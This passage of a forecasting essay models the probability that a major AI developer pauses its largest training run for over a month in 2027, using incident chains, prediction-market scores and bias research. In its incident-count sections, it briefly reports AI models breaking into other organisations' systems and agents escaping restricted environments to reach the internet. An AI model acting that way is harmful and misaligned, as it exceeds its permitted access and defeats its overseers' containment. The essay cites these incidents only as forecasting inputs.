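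Security incidents are more local, since one company's faulty test environment doesn't usually cause a leak at another. The five developers are therefore neither independent nor identical, and the answer for companies like those in the example would be between 39 and 50 per cent.

### Combining routes over a year

A developer can have more than one trigger in a year, so an annual forecast starts with the expected number of triggers rather than the probability of one. Suppose the five developers together have six serious incidents, each with a 4.5 per cent chance (0.45 × 0.4 × 0.25) of leading to a month-long halt of a developer's largest training run. The expected number of halts is then 6 × 0.045, or 0.27. If triggers arrive independently, the chance of at least one halt is 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 24 per cent.

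Halts can also start from a threshold finding, from a precautionary decision or from a governance event such as a new law. The safest way to combine these routes is to assign each halt to whatever stopped the run first. OpenAI's summer hold then belongs to the incident route, although the Astra finding may have prolonged it. With this rule no halt appears twice, and the expected numbers from different routes can simply be added:

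P(at least one month-long halt) = 1 − e^(−(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄))

Here m₁ to m₄ are the expected numbers of month-long halts from the four routes. Probabilities, unlike expected numbers, should not be added, because two routes can both produce a halt in the same year. In the central case below, the four routes have a 24, 11, 20 and 2 per cent chance of producing a halt. These sum to 57 per cent, but the chance of at least one halt is 47 per cent.

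Governance events enter this sum once for the whole industry, however many developers they stop.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that forecasters should avoid long chains altogether because of an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplied together, those chances come to less than 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, which left him with a 25 per cent chance by Silver's figures. Prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent.

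*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes in full the three habits Yudkowsky blames for the fallacy. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities, or adjust too little when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Second, they overlook other ways to reach the outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic, who can always think of another step, can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero. Eight steps at 80 per cent each give only 17 per cent.

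This criticism applies to forecasts of training halts. A forecaster could split a declaration into detection, reporting, escalation, legal review and a decision, give each step a 70 per cent probability, and conclude that a declaration is unlikely before estimating the probability of a halt. Overlooking other routes would be just as harmful, because a chain that required an incident or a threshold finding would have ruled out Anthropic's 2026 delay.

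But the chain rule is a theorem, so the fault must lie in the inputs or the choice of steps. The blogger jefftk makes this argument to defend his own chain, which estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Yudkowsky had called that chain an egregious example of the fallacy. jefftk replies that he made every step conditional on the earlier ones and saw only one realistic path to success. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He adds that businesses routinely multiply steps to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, with fairly good results, and that Yudkowsky offered only two examples of failure.

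He concedes the most difficult point, that it is hard to imagine a surprising series of events and fully absorb what it would imply. His first version also included so many "other" ways to fail that they alone added up to 75 per cent. The website comparison is weaker than it looks, because a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors, while training halts are too rare to measure this way. Forecasters of rare events have to imagine the conditional probabilities, which is where Yudkowsky expects mistakes.

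Judging the whole outcome at once is also unreliable. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most chose the seven draws, which had a 48 per cent chance of winning, over the single draw, which had a 50 per cent chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which had a 52 per cent chance. People start from the probability of one event and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Someone who judges the model question by intuition could make both mistakes, overestimating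 the chance of a halt at each company and underestimating the chance that at least one of the five will halt.

The choice of inputs can matter far more than the multiple-stage fallacy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied several premises and got a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave his own quick numbers, which came to 77 per cent. He thought this was a little low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all the conditions being met. But he attributed most of the gap between the two estimates to disagreement about the facts.

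### The opposite error: adding up many routes

Listing many routes to a halt can make it look too likely. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people give an event a higher probability when its description breaks it into components. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, adds that the probabilities people give to the parts separately generally sum to more than the probability they give to the whole. For example, a forecaster might give "a security incident" a 20 per cent chance of causing a long halt, but give a stolen model, an escaped agent, a hacked supplier, a malicious employee and a leaked dataset 8 per cent each, for a total of 40 per cent.

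The bias is not universal. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to less than 100 per cent. So it would be wrong to scale down every list by a fixed amount. For training halts, the most practical protection is to use few routes and to base at least one step in each on a count of real cases where one exists. The estimate below uses four routes, with at most four steps in each.

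### The estimate for 2027

One input is a count of serious incidents, including those after which training continued. KTVU lists four disclosures between July and September 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, in which the developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's September escape brings the count to five. Some training stopped after both OpenAI incidents and after the Anthropic one, while Meta and Google disclosed no halt. The count excludes attempts to hack a Canadian government website, which KTVU also lists, because the researchers who reported them did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

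If disclosures continued at the rate of five in five months, there would be 11 in the eleven months during which a halt can begin under the model question. That is probably too many. Google's incident took place in May, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, so some of the 2026 disclosures came from a backlog. The central case therefore assumes six disclosures.

Three of the five incidents led to some halt. Giving the 25 per cent figure from other industries the weight of four extra cases lowers the rate from 60 to 44 per cent, rounded to 45. One of the three halts certainly covered a developer's largest run and another probably did, but developers have since put more effort into containing problems. OpenAI's own tests found that agents could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, and The Tribune reports that the company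 responded with software patches and tighter network restrictions. Better isolation should let a developer stop one workload without stopping the rest, so the central figure is 40 per cent.

Neither OpenAI hold would meet the model question's length requirement. If the 75 per cent figure from drug holds counts as a third case, the chance of passing 30 days is 0.75 / 3, or 25 per cent. Giving that figure more weight would be hard to justify, because a developer that repairs its own systems can restart as soon as it likes.

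The threshold route starts from the two borderline findings of 2026. One was about Astra's hacking ability, and OpenAI acted on it. The other was about the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic did not treat it as crossing a threshold. The precautionary route has one known case, so nearly all its inputs are judgements.

In the table, "measured" inputs come from counts of AI developers' behaviour, "borrowed" inputs come from another industry, and "judged" inputs are opinions. The first row for each of the first three routes gives an expected number for all five developers from January to November 2027. Each percentage is conditional on the rows above it for the same route.

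| Route | Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Serious incidents | 4 | 6 | 9 | Measured, then reduced by judgement |
| | Developer stops some training | 30% | 45% | 60% | Measured and borrowed |
| | The stop covers its largest run | 30% | 40% | 50% | Measured, then reduced by judgement |
| | It lasts more than 30 days | 15% | 25% | 35% | Measured and borrowed |
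| Threshold finding | Findings close to a halt threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | Measured, then reduced by judgement |
| | Developer acts as if the model may have crossed it | 30% | 50% | 60% | Measured |
| | It holds back its largest run, which no incident had already stopped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Judged |
| | The hold lasts more than 30 days | 30% | 40% | 50% | Judged |
| Precaution | Large runs due to start before safeguards are ready | 2 | 3 | 4 | Judged |
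| | Leaders accept this as a reason to wait | 10% | 25% | 40% | Judged |
| | They delay the largest run | 50% | 60% | 70% | Judged |
| | The delay lasts more than 30 days | 40% | 50% | 60% | Judged |
| Governance event | Expected month-long halts | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Judged |

Multiplying down each route and adding the results gives the expected number of month-long halts.

| | Low | Central | High |
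|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.054 | 0.270 | 0.945 |
| Threshold finding | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| Precaution | 0.040 | 0.225 | 0.672 |
| Governance event | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.117 | 0.635 | 2.027 |
| Chance of at least one | 11% | 47% | 87% |

Each column describes a possible state of the whole industry in 2027. In the low case, developers repair faults quickly, keep their largest runs going and treat Anthropic's delay as an exception. In the high case, the habits of autumn 2026 spread to other companies, and better monitoring reveals more incidents. The central case lies between them. Because all the inputs in a column move together, averaging the three probabilities accounts for a shared attitude, as the example of cautious and racing companies did.

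Weights of 40 per cent on the low case, 40 on the central and 20 on the high give an answer to the model question of 0.4 × 11 + 0.4 × 47 + 0.2 × 87, or about 41 per cent. The low case gets twice the weight of the high one because only two of the five developers have disclosed any halt, and because a halt qualifies only if it is a long stop of one particular run with usable dates. These weights are judgements too. Weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent would give 48 per cent.

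If we ignored the shared attitude and averaged the expected numbers before converting them to a probability, the answer would be 51 per cent. The difference of ten percentage points comes from the same effect that lowered the probability in the five-company example from 50 to 39 per cent.

About four-fifths of the expected halts in the central case come from incidents and precautionary decisions. The precautionary inputs have the least evidence behind them, and most of that evidence concerns one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic were the only developer willing to delay a run without an incident, the estimate of three opportunities a year would be too high. But the chance that its leaders would accept a shortfall as a reason to wait may be higher than 25 per cent, since they did so in 2026.

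### A delay already under way on 1 January 2027

Anthropic's pretraining delay does not count under the model question, even if the company extends it. Any delay at another developer that began in December 2026 and became known later does not count either.

The question can still resolve Yes. If Anthropic begins the run in January and stops it in April for safety reasons, a new count of days starts in April. A halt of 31 days or more to its largest RL run would also count, provided it began in 2027. Delaying a different pretraining run that had its own planned start in 2027 could count too. Renaming or resizing the postponed run would not make it a different run if it is still meant to produce the same next model.

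Another question writer could reasonably count any halt that covers more than 30 days of 2027. The question would then resolve Yes if Anthropic's delayed run had still not started by 1 February. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, which is a judgement, this change in wording alone would raise the overall forecast from 41 to about 53 per cent (1 − 0.59 × 0.8). The rise would be somewhat smaller if the cautious conditions that make new halts likely also made Anthropic more likely to extend its delay.

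A long extension would leave less of the year for a second delay, because Anthropic could hardly postpone another large pretraining run while the first was still delayed. The estimate leaves this effect out because it is negligible for a delay that ends in January.

### Partial and full pauses

For a partial pause, the chain can stop after the second row of the incident route. The expected number of incidents after which a developer stops some training is 1.2 in the low case, 2.7 in the central case and 5.4 in the high case. A few of these stops might become full pauses, but too few to change the result. The share of stops lasting more than 30 days is judged to be 20, 35 and 50 per cent in the same three cases. These shares are higher than for the largest run because delaying smaller workloads costs less. OpenAI kept some of its smaller workloads on hold for at least 43 days in the summer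 of 2026.

To estimate the expected number of full pauses, we multiply the expected number of month-long delays of the largest run by the share of those delays in which the developer also stops every other run above a stated size for more than 30 days. No developer is known to have done this, though OpenAI's 11-day pause in September came closest. We judge the share to be 2, 5 and 10 per cent in the three cases, which have the same weights as before.

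| Outcome at one or more of the five developers, beginning January to November 2027 | Low | Central | High | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pause of any length | 70% | 93% | Over 99% | 85% |
| Partial pause of more than 30 days | 21% | 61% | 93% | 52% |
| Delay of the largest run of more than 30 days | 11% | 47% | 87% | 41% |
| Full pause of more than 30 days | 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 5% |

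The estimates for partial pauses leave out threshold findings and precautionary decisions, so they are probably a little low. The 5 per cent estimate for a full pause is less reliable because almost three-quarters of it comes from the high case, in which a tenth of long delays become full pauses. No halt so far provides direct evidence for that one-in-ten rate.

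## Checking the estimate

The model question may not resolve until March 2028, so no one can score the 41 per cent estimate yet. In the meantime, forecasters can check how earlier forecasts of AI pauses turned out and whether the new figures are consistent with one another.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Metaculus question 21270, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), opened in March 2024. When 81 people had answered, the median forecast was 4 per cent and the mean was 6.7 per cent, so a few people must have given much higher forecasts. The forecast was 5 per cent with 82 forecasters, 2.5 per cent with 85, and 0.1 per cent with 129 by about October 2025. No developer is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline, so the scores below are based on an answer of No.

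Forecasts like this should fall as the deadline approaches. If a 5 per cent chance were spread evenly over the question's 22 months, about 0.6 per cent would be left for the last two and a half. The forecasters' estimate fell below that, so they had also become more sceptical. Traders on Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* put the chance higher, at 12 per cent, under the same criteria.

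Two related Metaculus questions also resolved as No. Question 18736, by jleibowich and will_aldred, resolved as No for all three companies in January 2025. It shows no final forecasts, so it can't be scored. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about whether developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Its 58 forecasters put the chance at 10 per cent.

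OpenAI's halt to some of its training was a surprise, judging by the price of Kalshi's contract on a pause before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) gives a price of 10 per cent on 3 June 2026, and Solflare listed 13 per cent five days later. The halt came about six weeks after that.

It is unclear whether or how Kalshi has settled the contract, because a search found no published result. Under the full terms, which allow company statements as evidence, the answer should be Yes.

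The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 21270, early | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Metaculus 21270, later | 2.5% | No | 0.0006 |
| Metaculus 21270, about October 2025 | 0.1% | No | 0.000001 |
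| Manifold's version of 21270 | 12% | No | 0.014 |
| Metaculus, joint statement | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Kalshi, 3 June 2026 | 10% | Yes, on the full terms | 0.81 |
| Kalshi, 8 June 2026 | 13% | Yes, on the full terms | 0.76 |

With one forecast from each question (5 per cent for 21270 and 10 per cent for the other two), the average score is 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. If the Kalshi question had resolved No, the average would have been below 0.01.

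### What one surprise can show

If forecasters correctly give many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of those events will happen. The forecast for each event that happens will get a Brier score of 0.81, so a single score of that size doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong.

The pause is still some evidence against them. Suppose an observer was 90 per cent sure in June that Kalshi's price of 10 per cent was right, and thought that if it was wrong, the true chance was 50 per cent. The pause was five times as likely if the price was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence in the price should fall to 64 per cent: 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5).

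The price also reflected the views of very few people. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in the previous 24 hours and about $5,000 since the contract opened. A similar market on Manifold, which covered any large technology company, was at 25 per cent in May and had three traders.

The methods used here for 2027 would not have done better. With no known halt in 187 developer-months up to the end of May 2026, the Gamma-Poisson method gives about a 7 per cent chance that at least one of four developers would halt in the next seven months, which would have scored 0.87. An incident chain would have had little data to draw on, because developers first disclosed break-ins by their models in July. Both methods assume that recent conditions will continue, so they can miss a sudden change.

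Prices rose quickly once pauses had happened. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a price from Polymarket, another prediction market. A 40 per cent chance over three weeks is roughly 50 times as high per day as Kalshi's 10 per cent over seven months, although Polymarket's question covered only one company. The outcome is hard to score because Anthropic disclosed its delay in October but the run had been due in November. The 40 per cent forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16 if the answer is No and 0.36 if it is Yes.

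### Coherence checks

Some sets of forecasts can't all be right, whatever happens. Four checks catch most of these errors.

| Rule | Figures for 2027 |
|---|---|
| A full pause cannot be likelier than a halt of any kind | 5% against 59%, both for more than 30 days |
| A 60-day delay cannot be likelier than a 30-day delay | 23% against 41% |
| One developer cannot be likelier to halt than any of the five | For example, Anthropic at 20% against 41% |
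| The yearly figure must fit the monthly one | 41% over eleven months is an average of 4.7% a month |

The right comparison for the first check is the chance that a developer stops at least some training, because a partial pause, as defined here, excludes a full one. Adding the threshold, precautionary and governance routes to the earlier 52 per cent for a month-long partial pause gives 59 per cent.

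The 60-day figure assumes that a halt that has lasted 30 days is as likely to last another 30 as it was to last the first 30. An incident hold with a 25 per cent chance of passing 30 days therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of passing 60. The figure also assumes that government-ordered halts last at least 60 days.

The estimates for individual developers set both a lower and an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them pauses. Suppose a forecaster gives Anthropic a 20 per cent chance of pausing, OpenAI 18, Google DeepMind 5, Meta 4 and xAI 3. The chance that at least one pauses must be between 20 per cent, the highest single figure, and 50 per cent, their sum. If the developers' decisions were independent, it would be 42 per cent.

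Prices on different sites can fail this check. An older list of Manifold markets shows a 16 per cent chance that OpenAI alone would voluntarily pause capabilities research before 2027, which is higher than Kalshi's June price for a market covering four companies and any kind of AI research. It would be inconsistent for one person to hold both estimates on the same day, but the prices date from different times, so they don't prove that anyone did.

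The monthly check guards against the common mistake of underestimating how monthly chances accumulate. A 10 per cent chance each month gives a 69 per cent chance over eleven months. The monthly chance also need not stay constant. With the weights used for the low, central and high cases, the chance that a qualifying delay begins in January 2027 is about 6 per cent. It then falls with each month that passes without one, because the low case becomes more likely.

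### How splitting an event changes its probability

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge a list of causes when some are missing. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 per cent of failures to that branch.

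Another group saw a diagram that omitted the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, this group should have assigned about 47 per cent to "all other problems", but it assigned only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes. In another test, people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

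Tversky and Koehler's support theory explains the effect of splitting. They proposed that people judge how likely A is, compared with B, by the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, which depends on how someone describes the event. Naming the parts of A brings more evidence to mind, which raises s(A). In one experiment, students estimated a 32 per cent chance that a randomly chosen American death had an unnatural cause, but their separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to 53 per cent.

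For training halts, the two findings suggest opposite errors in the estimate. The chain has four routes and no "other" branch, so the estimate may be too low. If unlisted routes added 0.05 expected halts, the central case would rise from 47 to 50 per cent. But naming the four routes separately may have raised the estimate.

### Estimating the whole and the chain separately

A forecaster can use this conflict by making two estimates, one by judging the question as a whole and one from the chain. The forecaster should write down the first before building the chain, so that the chain can't influence it. If the two differ by more than about ten percentage points, the forecaster should look for the cause before changing either.

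The pause record can also be used to estimate the overall probability directly. Counting each early month as a quarter of a month gave a 59 per cent chance over a full year, or 57 per cent over the eleven months in which a halt can begin. The chain gave 41 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a delay to the one observed. With that half, the record implies about 1.1 month-long delays in those eleven months (1.5 × 55 / 73), against 0.64 in the chain's central case. Without it, the record implies 0.75. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the chain's greater weight on the low case. This breakdown is a reason to stay nearer 41 per cent than 57, though one observed delay can't settle the matter.

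AI systems can provide another estimate of the overall probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had found them significantly worse at conditional questions. An AI forecast of the model question is therefore more useful than AI forecasts of each conditional step in the chain.

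### Varying one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the estimate depends on each input. The simplest version varies one input from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, the estimate is 47 per cent.

| Input | Range | Chance of a month-long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept unfinished safeguards as a reason to wait | 10% to 40% | 39% to 54% |
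| Serious incidents | 4 to 9 | 42% to 54% |
| A stop of the largest run after an incident lasts more than 30 days | 15% to 35% | 41% to 52% |
| Developer stops some training after an incident | 30% to 60% | 42% to 52% |
| Large runs due to start before safeguards are ready | 2 to 4 | 43% to 51% |
| Expected halts from governance events | 0.005 to 0.05 | 46% to 49% |

The input that affects the estimate most depends on a single decision at Anthropic. Research on how leaders decide whether safeguards are ready would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the chance of new legislation.

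Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty when inputs move together, as they do in the low and high cases. The overall estimate also depends on the weights given to the three cases, and moving ten percentage points of weight from the low case to the high one raises it by almost eight points.

### Conditional trees

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect the estimate, but not which news would reveal their values. FRI developed conditional trees to identify that news. Experts name events that would change their minds about a distant outcome, and the tree branches at each event. They then estimate the outcome's probability both if the event happens and if it does not.

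For *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and produced 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from each answer about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the trees' questions resolving in 2030 were judged nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. That ratio is uncertain because there were only eight judges.

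A simple measure of a question's value is how much its answer should improve the Brier score on average. This is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared change in the estimate multiplied by the probability of that answer. The table compares three questions using illustrative judgements.

| Question | Chance of Yes | Estimate if Yes | Estimate if No | Expected fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
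| Does Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI disclose a safety halt of any length by June 2027? | 36% | 61% | 29% | 0.023 |
| Is Anthropic's delayed run still waiting on 1 February 2027? | 20% | 56% | 37% | 0.006 |
| Does Congress pass a law in 2027 that lets a regulator block training? | 15% | 46% | 40% | 0.0005 |

A first halt at a third company would be about four times as informative as Anthropic's January decision, because it would show that halts had spread beyond the two developers that have disclosed them. A new law would add little to a forecast for 2027 unless a regulator used it in time, though it would probably get more press coverage than either event.

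An event can be informative about an outcome without causing it. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* paired the joint-statement question with the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if the companies made such a statement and in April 2028 if they did not. Companies might be more willing to make a statement when progress was already slow, so the gap doesn't show that a statement would delay AGI by two years. No statement came, so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast, and it will never be scored.

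### If Anthropic extends its delay

Suppose Anthropic announces on 1 February that its run has still not started. The extension would not count towards the model question, but it would be evidence about how cautious developers will be in 2027.

The update requires the probability of an extension in each case. Values of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, chosen by judgement, are consistent with the earlier overall figure of 20 per cent.

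| Case | Weight before | Chance of an extension | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Central | 40% | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 8% | 40% |

Dividing the products by their total, 20 per cent, gives the new weights. The estimate becomes 0.2 × 11 + 0.4 × 47 + 0.4 × 87, or about 56 per cent. If the run starts in January instead, the same method gives 37 per cent. If no other developer has halted by 1 February, both figures are slightly too high for a forecast made that day, because one month of the year has gone.

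Silence in February would be much weaker evidence than an announcement, because outsiders cannot see when pretraining starts. A forecaster who hears nothing should stay near 41 per cent until Anthropic confirms whether the run has begun.

### What should raise or lower the estimate

| Observation | Direction | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI discloses a safety halt | Up | Weight on the high case |
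| A developer stops its largest run after an incident | Up | Share of stops that cover the largest run |
| An outside evaluator reports that a model has crossed a halt threshold | Up | Number of threshold findings |
| A developer publishes start dates for its large runs | Up | Chance that a delay can be measured |
| Training continues after a serious incident | Down | Chance of a stop after an incident |
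| Anthropic starts its run without showing that it met its new standard | Down | Chance and length of precautionary delays |
| A competitor's model sharply narrows the leaders' advantage | Down | Leaders' willingness to wait |
| Months pass with no disclosed halt | Down | Weight on the high case |

Some of Anthropic's current work could raise or lower the estimate. According to Mathur, the company now assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and can be monitored before it uses them in training. A failed assessment could delay a run in 2027. But the restricted clusters Anthropic has already built should make a second delay for the same security work less likely.

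Progress in China could also affect leaders' willingness to wait. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI worry less about Chinese competitors because the two companies have made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) much harder. If he is right, a Chinese model that caught up with theirs would make a precautionary delay less likely.

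A forecaster should lower the estimate as months pass without news of a qualifying delay. If none has begun by the end of June 2027, the weights on the low, central and high cases become 52, 39 and 9 per cent, and the chance that one begins between July and November is about 18 per cent. The estimate should fall more slowly than these figures imply, because developers may disclose a halt weeks after it begins.
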